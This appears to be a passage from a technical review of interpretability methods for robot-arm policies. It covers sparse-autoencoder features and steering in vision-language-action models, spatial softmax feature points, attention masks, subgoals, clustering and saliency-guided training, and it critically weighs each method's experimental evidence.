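$$\text{score}_f=\frac{\text{mean with concept}-\text{mean without}}{\text{standard deviation}}\times(\text{share of samples in which } f \text{ is active}).$$

A feature that averages 3 with a bowl and 1 without, with a standard deviation of 1, scores 0.8 if it is active in 40% of samples. The study trained over 520 SAEs, each with four or eight times as many features as the layer has numbers and 64 features active at a time. It covered five VLAs trained by imitation (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5) and found features for 79 concepts. The comparison policy, ACT, also learned by imitation but takes no instructions.

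On LIBERO's ten longer tasks, the top π0.5 feature for each of three action concepts separated the tasks involving that concept from the rest with 100% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "interact" applied to only one of the ten tasks, and a feature that responded to that task's kitchen would also have scored 100%. With thousands of features to choose from, some are bound to separate ten tasks this well by chance.

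Jin and colleagues used timing, and their event labels don't depend on the SAE at all:

1. Find the turning points in the gripper's path, by choosing the fewest waypoints that reproduce the path when joined by straight lines.
2. Group similar turning points within each task, using the camera images, the gripper's state and the progress through the task. Keep groups that occur in at least half of the attempts.
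3. Score every feature by how closely its activity around those moments matches a brief spike, a step up or a step down.

A language model then describes each group of events, for example as a release. These descriptions apply to the events, and the researchers acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. The method also misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

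### Steering speed and height

Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA in simulation on ten long LIBERO tasks, running each task ten times per setting. They chose neurons whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held groups of 10 or 20 of them at a fixed level. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so the two groups barely differed in at least one setting. Because Häon and colleagues compared the groups with each other, the result doesn't show whether the "fast" group sped the arm up or the "slow" group slowed it down.

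They also steered neurons associated with "up" at different depths in the network. Steering those in the second half moved the gripper about 12 times as far on average as steering those in the first half.

For the real arm, a UR5, they fine-tuned π0-FAST on joystick demonstrations. In 75 of these the robot carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height, and in 120 it carried a toy seal to a plate at different speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so any link between the word "low" and a low path would have to come from the model's training before fine-tuning.

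Setting six "low" neurons to 10 gave the lowest gripper path of any condition, and setting the "slow" neurons gave the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the policy's normal movement was already high and fast. Adding these words to the instruction had less effect than setting the neurons.

Activating the "slow" neurons may reduce movement simply by disrupting the policy. Häon and colleagues checked this by setting six random neurons to 10, which had little effect. That is reassuring, but value vectors can differ in length, so the random intervention may not have been equally strong. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, and the researchers measured the actions it would have taken with steering. Three of the six neurons in the "slow" group had top words about safety instead of speed.

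Jin and colleagues later tried the same method on colour with a different policy, a fine-tuned π0.5. The policy used one arm of a two-armed Mobile ALOHA robot and had to approach red or yellow chips. The instruction named no colour, and the researchers steered with neurons whose words meant "red" or "yellow". The results overlapped with those for random neurons, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. This suggests that neurons with sensible words don't reliably control the matching behaviour, though it doesn't contradict the speed result.

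Scaling SAE features gave larger changes in height. In π0.5, Jin and colleagues amplified features by 1.5 and measured how high the arm lifted a bowl. One feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm and another by 6.1 cm, and every attempt still succeeded. An edit can therefore change how an arm does a task without making it fail, an effect that can't be detected from success rates alone. But the feature that added 6.1 cm came from the random comparison group, so the ranking by events wasn't needed to find it.

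In another test, on new starting positions, amplifying one event-ranked feature raised the bowl 0.9 cm higher than making no edit and 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature. Amplifying another event-ranked feature raised a milk carton higher than making no edit, but no higher than amplifying a random feature. When the instruction had nothing to do with moving objects, amplifying the bowl feature didn't increase the lift. At most, then, the feature adjusts the height of a lift that the policy is already making, so "lift the bowl" would be the wrong label.

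### Switching features off

Jin and colleagues also removed SAE features, one at a time, throughout each run. They chose the features by event timing, by average activity, or at random:

| Where | SAE features | No edit | Chosen by timing | Chosen by activity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 32,768 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 2,048 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
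| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 1,024 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features chosen by their timing mattered much more than features chosen only for being active. In π0.5's action expert, the part that produces the movement, removing almost any high-ranked feature stopped the arm from working, so the failure reveals little about what the feature represents.

A better test of a label is to remove the feature during an unrelated task. If a feature represents "releasing the mug", removing it shouldn't affect whether the robot can turn on a stove. Jin and colleagues chose features from events in one task, then removed them in that task and in another. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In π0.5's action expert, where they only weakened the features to 70% of their original strength, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points.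 The features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

Grant and colleagues also found that a feature's name can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, removing the feature chosen by their concept score left π0.5's success rate at 93%. Removing a feature chosen because it tracked the arm's movements reduced the success rate by 14 points. The concept feature's name may still have been correct, but the policy didn't need that one feature to do the task.

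Removing one feature had no effect in 28% of concept and task combinations in SmolVLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT, with the other models in between. Some of these null results may come from redundancy, as with the image filters in the Fetch and Jaco policies. Jin and colleagues found that removing single features from the first layer of π0.5's vision-language model had almost no effect, but removing 16 random features together reduced success on one set of tasks from 97.8% to 8%.

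### An object or a place?

Changing a feature can have a large and specific effect without establishing what the feature represents. In a typical training set, each object starts in nearly the same place every time, so a feature for "soup can" and a feature for "15 cm left of the plate" are active at the same times. Grant and colleagues argue that earlier steering studies couldn't distinguish the two features because they edited one direction while the task stayed the same.

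They therefore copied whole activations, recording them from π0.5's action expert during one task and inserting them at layers 16 and 17 while the arm faced another scene and instruction. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Random activations of the same size gave results close to chance. On a real UR10e arm, the copied activations made the arm perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object by 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 runs.

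Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy replays movements tied to fixed coordinates. The copying experiment seems to be weaker evidence for this than one would think from the numbers. Layer 17 is the last of the action expert's 18 layers, which are numbered from 0, so overwriting its output at every action position leaves the current scene almost no way to influence the movement. The arm would have gone to the old position even if the policy normally tracked objects perfectly.

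Their evidence from unmodified policies is more convincing. Changing the object's name in the instruction had no significant effect on where π0.5's gripper ended up. They also cite tests by Zhou and colleagues in which π0.5's success rate fell from over 90% to between 8% and 38% when objects were moved slightly.

A different experiment in the same study is a good model for testing a label. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in a scene where several tasks were possible. They then added one direction to an early layer of π0.5's vision-language model, computed from the difference between the real instruction and the filler:

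| Instruction and edit | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, plus a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

The last two rows show that not every push, or even every task-like push, gets the arm moving usefully. The arm is also much less likely to complete a particular task by accident than to slow down by accident. An SAE retained most of this signal. At a slightly later layer, the arm completed 64 of 150 attempts with a direction built from 32 SAE features, compared with 74 with the original direction.

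The direction has still not been shown to represent the soup can rather than a place on the table. It also restored a goal without an instruction present, which is easier than overriding an instruction.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some properties take more than one direction to represent. Suppose a policy stores a joint's angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta,\,\sin\theta)$, which moves around a circle. An SAE would probably cover the circle with many features, each active on a short arc, and a researcher might label one of them "elbow at 90°". Amplifying that feature would mostly push the point outside the circle, to an activation that the policy never normally produces. Changing the represented angle would require rotating the point around the circle.

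*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses block-sparse featurizers to deal with this. Each feature is a block of several numbers that switch on or off together:

$$\hat h=\sum_g z_gD_g,$$

where $z_g$ is now a short list of numbers and $D_g$ contains one direction for each. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows, for example, which angle the joint has. An SAE is the special case with one number per block.

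The researchers compared the two on MolmoAct2, a VLA fine-tuned on recorded robot episodes. Earlier work had trained SAEs on averaged activations or on fairly few of them, so the researchers used a training set of about 52 million separate activations from 45,344 episodes. Single blocks predicted properties such as gripper position and task progress better than single SAE features did, particularly in the middle and later layers.

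Some of the featurizers used a reconstruction error that depends on the action. If $g$ is the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the activation, an error $e$ changes that log-probability by about $e\cdot g$. With $g=(5,\,0)$, an error of $(0.1,\,0)$ changes it by 0.5, while an equally large error of $(0,\,0.1)$ has no effect. Training on the average of $(e\cdot g)^2$ made the overall reconstruction worse but preserved the predicted actions better. Using this error is a sensible response to cases like OpenVLA, where a reconstruction that looks excellent stops the arm from working.

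For the steering test, two objects stood at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. An automated search looked for the fewest features that would redirect the predicted reach to the other object. The researchers then tested the chosen features on 52 new combinations of scene and instruction. "Recovery" is the share of the effect of copying the whole activation that the chosen features reproduced:

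| What the edit changed | Blocks: number, recovery | SAE features: number, recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The object's noun | 2.15, 83.8% | 3.50, 81.9% |
| Image regions | 20.40, 84.6% | 36.25, 97.3% |
| The target's location | 1.00, 99.7% | 1.00, 98.2% |

The blocks needed fewer features than the SAE for the first two edits. But each block contains three numbers, so the image edit changed about 61 numbers with blocks and 36 with the SAE, which also recovered more of the effect. The blocks' advantage is mainly that there are fewer features to interpret. These results concern predicted movements, so they don't show whether the arm would have picked up the other object.

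The study also tested a label without steering. One block seemed to represent recovery from a failed attempt, and the researchers traced it back to the training data. Masking fewer than 1.4% of the training tokens removed the recovery behaviour from the policy. If masking the same number of unrelated tokens leaves recovery intact, the result strongly supports the label, because the tokens traced from the block would be the ones that taught the policy to recover.

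### Controls for a steering experiment

To support a feature's label, a steering effect should be larger than that of a random direction of equal size, appear mainly in the tasks that the label predicts, and leave unrelated abilities intact. The studies differ a lot in how much of this they checked:

| Study | Random comparison | Task success with edits | Wrong-task comparison | Repeated SAE training |
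|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | random neurons, on the real arm | not reported | none | no SAE |
| Grant and colleagues | random directions of equal size | reported | yes, for task directions | yes, for reconstruction |
| Jin and colleagues | random features and directions of equal size | reported | yes | yes, for reconstruction, rankings and removal |

Comparing edits of the same size can change the conclusion. When Jin and colleagues weakened the best-timed SAE feature in π0.5's last action layer to 60%, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0%. An equally large push along a principal component, one of the directions in which the activations vary most, lowered success to 79.5%, and one along the best-timed of 64 random directions lowered it to 89.0%. Weakening the SAE feature reduced success the most, but the 2.5-point margin over the principal component is small enough to be chance.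 In OpenVLA, none of the edits in this test, including the one to the SAE feature, had a clear effect.

The effect of an edit also depends on how long it lasts. Removing a feature from π0.5's last action layer for a whole run reduced success to 16.7% on tasks that the policy otherwise completed. Removing it for only the last 30 steps before the usual finishing time left success at 71.1%, compared with 91.7% for a random feature. A long edit can push the arm into situations it has rarely encountered, which may cause some of the failures attributed to the missing feature.

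Some features respond to a single recorded episode. Jin and colleagues describe work by Swann and colleagues that sorts SAE features into general and memorised ones. A memorised feature could easily get a convincing label. If it activates only while the arm lifts a red mug in one demonstration, someone watching that clip might label it "lifting" or "red mug", and steering it might even reproduce part of the movement. Counting how many episodes activate a feature is a simple first check. Jin and colleagues' scores reduce this risk somewhat, because they average over many attempts and use only events that recur.

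Features can also change when researchers train the SAE again. Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. Between any two of them, at most two of the top five features had a match. Yet removing the top three features from each SAE for π0.5's action expert always caused a large loss, between 67.0 and 88.7 points on average. This is fairly solid evidence that the layer contains directions the arm needs. Claims about what one numbered feature means are much less solid, unless a second SAE finds the same feature.

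All the policies in these experiments learned by imitation. An SAE needs only recorded activations, so researchers could train one the same way on an arm policy that learned from reward. Jin and colleagues' event method should also work on such a policy, since it finds events from the gripper's path. Researchers could also use a critic to label features, by looking for those that become active just before the expected reward drops.

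An SAE trained before a VLA is tuned with reinforcement learning may not work afterwards, so this should be checked first. Oh and colleagues found that most of π0.5's improvement under PPO came from modules that do not depend on the scene, which suggests that many scene features could survive the tuning. But those modules adjust the activations that the SAE takes as input, so the SAE might reconstruct them badly even if the policy still represents the scene in much the same way.

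## Networks built so that their features can be read

Researchers can design a policy network so that some of its internal numbers have a known meaning, such as a position in the camera image, rather than use a sparse autoencoder to look for readable features in a network that wasn't designed to have them. Later layers may still not use those numbers, so researchers need to test how the numbers affect the arm.

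### One point per image channel

A camera-based policy usually starts with layers of image filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a grid of responses, called a channel. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, introduced a way to turn each channel into a single point, now usually known as the spatial softmax. If channel $c$ has the response $a_{cij}$ at the grid position with coordinates $(x_{ij},y_{ij})$, then

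$$s_{cij}=\frac{e^{a_{cij}}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{a_{ci'j'}}},\qquad f_{cx}=\sum_{i,j}s_{cij}\,x_{ij},\qquad f_{cy}=\sum_{i,j}s_{cij}\,y_{ij}.$$

The first formula turns the responses into weights that add up to 1. The other two use these weights to average the positions, which gives the point $(f_{cx},f_{cy})$.

Take a 3-by-3 grid whose coordinates run from −1 to 1 in each direction. The filter's response is 3 at the middle of the right edge and 0 everywhere else. Since $e^3\approx20.1$ and $e^0=1$, the exponentials add up to 28.1. The right column counts positively, the left column counts negatively and the middle column drops out, so

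$$f_x=\frac{(20.1+1+1)-(1+1+1)}{28.1}\approx0.68,\qquad f_y=0.$$

The point is closer to the centre than the true position, $(1,0)$, because the other eight positions also get some weight. With a response of 6 instead of 3, it would be at $(0.98,0)$. Levine and colleagues' channels have 109 × 109 positions, so a single position needs a response about 9.4 higher than the background to get even half the weight.

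Their network has 32 channels, each of which gives the two coordinates of a point in the image. Two layers of 40 units turn these 64 coordinates, along with readings of the arm's pose and velocity, into torques. The layers get nothing else from the camera, so an engineer who plots the 32 points sees all the visual information the layers receive, which no saliency map can guarantee.

But the points leave a lot out, because different scenes can produce the same point:

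| Responses on the 3-by-3 grid | Point |
|---|---|
| 3 at the centre, 0 elsewhere | (0, 0) |
| 3 at the left edge and 3 at the right edge, 0 elsewhere | (0, 0) |
| 0 everywhere | (0, 0) |

A point in the middle could mean one object in the middle, two objects with one on each side, or no object at all. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each feature is always in view and appears only once. If a filter responded equally to a red ball and a red cube, its point would land between them, and the arm might reach for empty table. A lookalike that produced a weaker response would shift the point less, since a response that is lower by 3 gets only about a twentieth of the weight.

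The points are also unlabelled. A researcher can see that one follows a bottle cap, but has to infer from many images whether the filter responds to the cap, its colour or an edge that happens to be there.

### Feature points on a real arm

Levine and colleagues tested the design on a physical PR2 robot. They used guided policy search, in which the network copies trajectories found by reinforcement learning, and compared three policies. One trained its vision and control layers together. The second kept feature points from a network trained only to locate the target. The third used that network's estimate of the target's position. The table gives success rates at the training positions:

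| Task | Trained together | Fixed feature points | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a coat hanger on a rack | 100% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Put a block into a shape-sorting cube | 96.3% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Fit a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 91.1% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| Screw a cap onto a bottle | 88.9% | 55.6% | not reported |

The estimated position is the easiest of these to read, because an engineer could check it with a ruler. But it was accurate only to about 1 cm, and many of the tasks allow an error of only a few millimetres. Comparing the last two columns suggests that forcing the visual information into a quantity people have a name for can make the policy perform worse.

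The spatial softmax does not seem to have reduced accuracy. When the researchers trained networks to locate the target, the average error was 1.30 cm with feature points and between 2.59 and 4.75 cm with three standard designs. The standard designs have many more weights, so they overfit more easily on a small set of images. Each complete policy took three to four hours to train, including about 15 minutes of arm trials.

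In pictures, the points tended to land on the target and the robot, for example on the left pole of the clothes rack. In the bottle task, they ignored a second bottle in the background that was absent during training. The robot's other arm held the target during training, and Levine and colleagues covered that arm with cloth. Otherwise the policy could have used the arm to locate the target, and would have failed to locate it once it stood on a table.

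None of this shows which points drive the torques, and Kim and Choi later found high relevance scores on apparently irrelevant points in successful policies of this type. With only 64 coordinates, a researcher could easily test this directly by shifting one point slightly to the right while the arm is moving and seeing whether the gripper follows. Levine and colleagues don't seem to have tried this.

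### Masks that a policy looks through

An attention mask gives each place in an image a number between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the pixels or features there by that number. If the number is 0, the contents of that place don't reach the next layer. The mask is a stronger basis for an explanation than a saliency map drawn afterwards, because it is part of the computation.

However, a dark region can still matter. A feature value of 50 multiplied by a mask value of 0.02 gives 1, the same as a feature value of 2 multiplied by a mask value of 0.5. The network also computes the mask from the image, so an object in a dark region could affect the action by changing the mask elsewhere. Features from a bright region reach the next layer, but that layer may not use them.

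*MaDi* (2023) tested a mask of this kind on a real arm. A small mask network learns from the reward alone to dim distractions in the camera image, and it adds only 0.2% more parameters. On a visual reaching task for a UR5 arm with videos playing in the background, MaDi outperformed the methods it was compared with. The improvement suggests that the mask affects the arm's actions. But training doesn't separately penalize bright regions, so a region may stay bright only because it does no harm. The researchers list clearer masks as future work.

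### Why a mask can miss its object

Pham and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that ordinary image filters can shift an attention mask away from the object it should highlight. A filter processes a small window of the image, then moves along by a few pixels. If the step is smaller than the window, neighbouring windows overlap. The filter's outputs form a grid smaller than the image, and software has to stretch this grid to draw the mask over the image. The stretched cells don't overlap, so they don't line up with the original windows.

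For an image $W$ pixels wide, a window of $L$ pixels and a step of $S$ pixels, consider an object $l$ pixels from the left edge of window $m$, counting from 0. Its true position minus its position on the stretched mask is

$$D=mS(1-r)+l\Big(1-\frac{rS}{L}\Big),\qquad r=\frac{W}{W+S-L}.$$

With $W=84$, $L=8$ and $S=4$, $r$ is 1.05. An object at the right edge of the first window has $m=0$ and $l=8$, so $D=8(1-0.525)=3.8$. The highlight appears 3.8 pixels too far left, enough to miss a small ball. On an arm's camera image, a similar error could move a highlight from the gripper to the object next to it. An object where windows overlap can also produce several highlights because it belongs to several windows.

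If the step equals the window, $r$ is 1 and the error disappears. But filters without overlap learn less efficiently, so Pham and Cangelosi's Interpretable Feature Extractor uses two modules:

1. Human-Understandable Encoding applies filters without overlap, so each feature vector $z_i$ comes from its own patch of the image. Two small layers give the patch a score $e_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into the mask, $\alpha_i=e^{e_i}/\sum_k e^{e_k}$. The module then multiplies each $z_i$ by $\alpha_i$.
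2. Agent-Friendly Encoding processes these weighted features with ordinary overlapping filters, which help the agent learn.

The mask is therefore accurately placed, but the second module is as hard to read as any other image network. The mask could also mislead because its values must add up to 1, so it highlights part of the image even when the policy doesn't need the camera. This could happen if a camera were added to arm policies like those in Habitat 2.0 that picked up objects without one.

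Pham and Cangelosi tested the extractor on 57 Atari games but not on an arm. They built it into Rainbow, an algorithm that learns $Q$-values, and trained for 50 million frames. A score of 100% matches a human player:

| Network | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Rainbow network | 922% | 140% |
| Overlapping filters with attention | 955% | 146% |
| First module only | 896% | 134% |
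| Both modules | 944% | 157% |

(The published table has the words "mean" and "median" the other way round. This is probably a mistake, because a few games with enormous scores normally pull the mean far above the median.)

The full extractor learned about as much as the ordinary networks from the same number of frames, so the readable mask reduced reward little or not at all. The version without overlapping filters did worst on both measures, as the researchers expected. The differences are fairly small and are reported without error margins, so it isn't clear that the extractor is better than ordinary attention.

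Pham and Cangelosi judged readability by eye. They describe their masks as clear and accurate in all 57 games. In an earlier attention model that draws several masks at once, one mask for Space Invaders was shifted towards the top left of the enemies and another towards the bottom left. The comparison is good evidence that the new masks are better placed. But the researchers had to repeat training on games such as Tennis, where an agent that got stuck doing nothing produced a blurred mask. They also report no test of whether the highlighted objects determine the action. A simple check would be to cover the brightest patches, then an equal number of dark ones, and compare the effects on the action.

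### A mask trained after the policy

SSINet, an earlier mask network, comes closer to answering that question. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, first train a policy $\pi$ with PPO and freeze it. They then record 50,000 of its observations and actions and train a second network to produce a mask $m(s)$ for each image $s$. The loss is

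$$\sum_s\tfrac12\big\lVert\pi(m(s)\odot s)-\pi(s)\big\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m(s)\rVert_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. The first term penalises any change in the action when the policy sees only the masked image. The second penalises bright areas, and raising $\alpha$ makes the mask smaller. As the researchers raised it for a simulated car, the mask narrowed to the inner edges of the lane markings, and nearby markings outlasted distant ones.

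The original policy doesn't need the mask, so SSINet is a post hoc explanation unless the masked policy is used for control. SSINet adds a second round of training but doesn't change how the original policy learns.

Shi and colleagues let the masked policy drive the car on ten maps, and it collected more reward than the original policy on nine. They take this as evidence that the mask keeps what matters and removes the rest. This behavioural test shows that the visible regions are enough to drive well, but it also counts against the mask as an explanation of the original policy. If hiding the background improves the driving, the original policy must have been reacting to the background, and the mask leaves out that part of its behaviour.

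They also trained new agents that could see only the pixels selected by each of three methods:

| Game | SSINet mask | Perturbation saliency | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

SSINet's masks preserve more of the information needed to play. But a new agent can learn to use information that the original ignored, as with Taghian Jazi's retrained robots. A mask that leaves more of the screen visible would also have an advantage.

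Shi and colleagues didn't test their method on a robot arm, where one of their problems would probably recur. The mask hides a pixel by multiplying it by 0, which makes it black, so it can't hide an object that is already black. In Tennis, they had to brighten every pixel slightly before the method worked. An arm with a black gripper would need a similar correction.

### Subgoals for a simulated arm

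A policy can also expose an intermediate decision, such as where to move an object next. *Dot-to-Dot* (Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) splits the policy into two agents. The high-level agent receives the scene and the final goal and chooses a subgoal. The low-level agent receives the scene and the subgoal and chooses the arm's movements. After a fixed number of steps, the high-level agent chooses a new subgoal, and the last subgoal is always the final goal.

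An untrained high-level agent would choose useless subgoals, so training starts with random ones near the object's current position:

$$g_{\text{sub}}=g_{\text{now}}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma),$$

where the last term is random noise of size $\sigma$. These are easier to reach than distant goals. The high-level agent gradually takes over the choice as it learns which subgoals lead to the final goal. Both agents also learn from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay, as the lever policy did.

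Beyret and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a Fetch arm that pushed a block or picked it up, and on a Shadow Hand that had to turn a block. The readable subgoals added very little training time on the two arm tasks. Over five training runs per method, the method was slightly slower than DDPG with hindsight replay to learn pushing and slightly faster to learn picking up. DDPG without hindsight replay learned neither task in the same time.

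When the trained agent used one subgoal before the final goal, it placed that subgoal roughly halfway between the block and its destination. In the pushing task, it also kept the subgoals close to the tabletop, although it could have chosen points inside the table or in the air.

To show how the agent chose subgoals, Beyret and colleagues put the block and its destination at opposite corners of the table. They divided the table into a grid and coloured each position by the high-level critic's value $Q(s,g_{\text{sub}},g)$, the expected reward if that position became the subgoal. After one round of training, the values were all similar but slightly higher near the destination. After full training, they varied much more and were highest around the middle of the table. They conclude that the agent had learned a notion of distance.

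The map is easy to read, and it shows the alternatives the agent rated poorly as well as the one it preferred. But it comes from the critic, so the actor's choice may not be exactly at the peak. Beyret and colleagues didn't test whether seeing the map helped people predict the arm's behaviour. On an empty table, most people would probably guess a point near the middle without the map. The map would be more informative with an obstacle, because the subgoal could show which way round it the arm planned to go.

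The subgoal probably affects the movement, because the low-level agent doesn't receive the final goal until the last stage. Until then, the subgoal is its only information about where the object should go. Training on random subgoals also gives the agent practice at reaching whichever one it is given. Still, it may not follow subgoals exactly. In one example, the Shadow Hand missed its subgoal but turned the block far enough in the right direction to reach the final goal afterwards. Placing subgoals by hand in unusual positions and measuring where the block went would show how closely the agent follows them, but the study reports no such test.

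The low-level agent is an ordinary DDPG network, and its movements remain unexplained. We can't tell from a subgoal 15 cm to the left why the gripper pushes the block from a particular side or how it will respond if the block slips. Many failures on an arm happen at this level, so explaining it would still require Shapley values, saliency maps or other methods.

### Clusters of similar situations

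A network can sort its internal states into groups rather than expose a position or a subgoal. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) add a module that does this sorting while the policy trains. A small network reduces each state's features to a two-dimensional point. The module then assigns the point to the nearest of a few learned centres, and that centre's index becomes an extra input to the policy.

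The two-dimensional map is useful only if states with similar features stay close together. An earlier version of the work, *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024), measures the similarity of states $i$ and $j$ as

$$p_{ij}=\frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}d_{kl}},\qquad d_{ij}=\Big(1+\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{20}\Big)^{-10.5},$$

where $h_i$ is the list of features for state $i$. Two states at a distance of 1 have $d=0.60$, while two at a distance of 3 have $d=0.02$, so close pairs dominate. The same formula applied to the two-dimensional points gives $q_{ij}$, and the loss $-\sum p_{ij}\log q_{ij}$ pushes the two sets of similarities to agree. A second loss moves each centre towards the points assigned to it. Both have little weight while the agent plays badly and more as its score improves.

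The researchers tested the module with PPO on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, where the scenery changes between attempts. They did not test it on a robot arm. Over three training runs per game, the scores stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

They chose eight clusters. In Ninja, one cluster contained states where the character walked along a ledge before jumping to a higher one, and another contained the final approach to a mushroom at the right-hand end. Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters, each rating two of three games. On average, they rated their agreement that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and their agreement that the skills helped them understand the agent's decisions between 4.1 and 4.5. These ratings measure plausibility, and the raters had already read a description of each skill.

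Zhang and colleagues argue that deep RL groups situations by meaning on its own, but their evidence is mixed. A t-SNE plot of features from ordinary PPO showed no clear clusters, while features from the network with the module did separate. At least some of the grouping therefore seems to come from the extra losses. This means the clusters may not describe a policy trained without the module, though that isn't a problem for someone who just wants a readable policy.

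The clusters suggested an explanation for one failure. In Ninja, the character walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time, and the agent's state stayed in the "approach the mushroom" cluster even though no mushroom was in view. A wall like the one at the end of the level was visible, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the agent relied on the wall to decide when to make its final approach. Removing the wall from the scene would test this.

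Researchers could also test the cluster itself by keeping the image the same and changing the cluster number that the policy receives. If the character jumped when the number changed from "approach the mushroom" to "prepare to jump", the change in number would have caused the jump. The researchers don't appear to have tried this. The policy also receives the full set of features, so it could be ignoring the cluster number entirely.

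On a robot arm, clusters might separate reaching, grasping and lifting, which would help an engineer find which stage of an attempt went wrong. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that the clusters become muddled when a policy is far from optimal, so the method may work worst on the policies that most need debugging.

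## Training objectives and simpler policy forms

Masks, subgoals and clusters make one part of a policy readable through its architecture. Engineers can also change what training optimises, or replace the policy network with something much smaller. Either change may reduce the policy's reward.

### Reward minus a penalty

The general form of an interpretability-aware objective is

$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\pi).$$

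$J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward. $\Omega(\pi)$ is a penalty that should be lower for policies that are easier to understand, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

For the Fetch reaching task, the penalty could be the number of sensor readings that the policy uses. Here are three invented policies and their scores under different weights:

| Policy | Readings used | Reward | Score, $\lambda=0.1$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ | Score, $\lambda=10$ |
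|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses everything | 13 | −10 | −11.3 | −23 | −140 |
| Uses only the gripper's and target's positions | 6 | −12 | −12.6 | −18 | −72 |
| Always makes the same movement | 0 | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

With a small weight, the full policy scores highest on the training objective. With a weight of 1, a slightly slower policy that depends on fewer readings scores highest. Above about 4.7, the highest-scoring policy never reaches the target. That policy is very easy to understand but fails at the task, so researchers should report the reward alongside any measure of readability.

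A low penalty doesn't guarantee an understandable policy, because training can lower the penalty without simplifying what the network computes. Suppose a network multiplies a reading by 2 in one layer and by 3 in the next, and the penalty is the size of the first weight. Training can change the weights to 0.2 and 30, which cuts the penalty by 90%, but the output is still six times the reading. A penalty on the number of readings used is harder to lower this way, but a network can still combine six readings in a way that nobody can follow.

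A strict limit on the policy's form, such as a maximum size for a decision tree, works like a penalty that is zero within the limit and infinite beyond it. As with other penalties, a policy can satisfy the limit and still be unreadable.

### Training a policy to depend on fewer pixels

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, use saliency maps during training. Their method, SGQN, adds two losses to an actor-critic algorithm:

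1. Guided backpropagation produces a saliency map for the critic's $Q$-value. A mask $M$ keeps the highest-scoring pixels and blanks out the rest.
2. The first loss penalises any difference between the critic's estimates for the full and masked images: $L_C=\mathbb E\big[(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M,a))^2\big]$. The critic's objective becomes its usual loss plus $\lambda L_C$.
3. The second loss trains an extra part of the network to predict the original mask from an altered image, made by blending the camera image with a random photograph. The image encoder therefore has to preserve information about which pixels mattered.

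If the critic values an action at 8 on the full image and at 5 on the masked one, $L_C$ is 9 for that example. A critic that gave every image the same value would have an $L_C$ of zero, so only the usual loss prevents training from producing such a critic.

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents against a fixed background and tested them on new ones. Their main tests use five simulated control tasks, none of which involves a robot arm. The closest to manipulation is "finger spin", in which a jointed finger spins an object. The table shows average reward over the five tasks. The easy test replaces the background with video, and the hard test also replaces the ground and shadows:

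| Training method | Original scene | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the masking loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With the mask-prediction loss | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In this case the extra losses increased reward even in the original scene. They also helped on finger spin, where SGQN scored 822 in the hard test and the best competing method 309.

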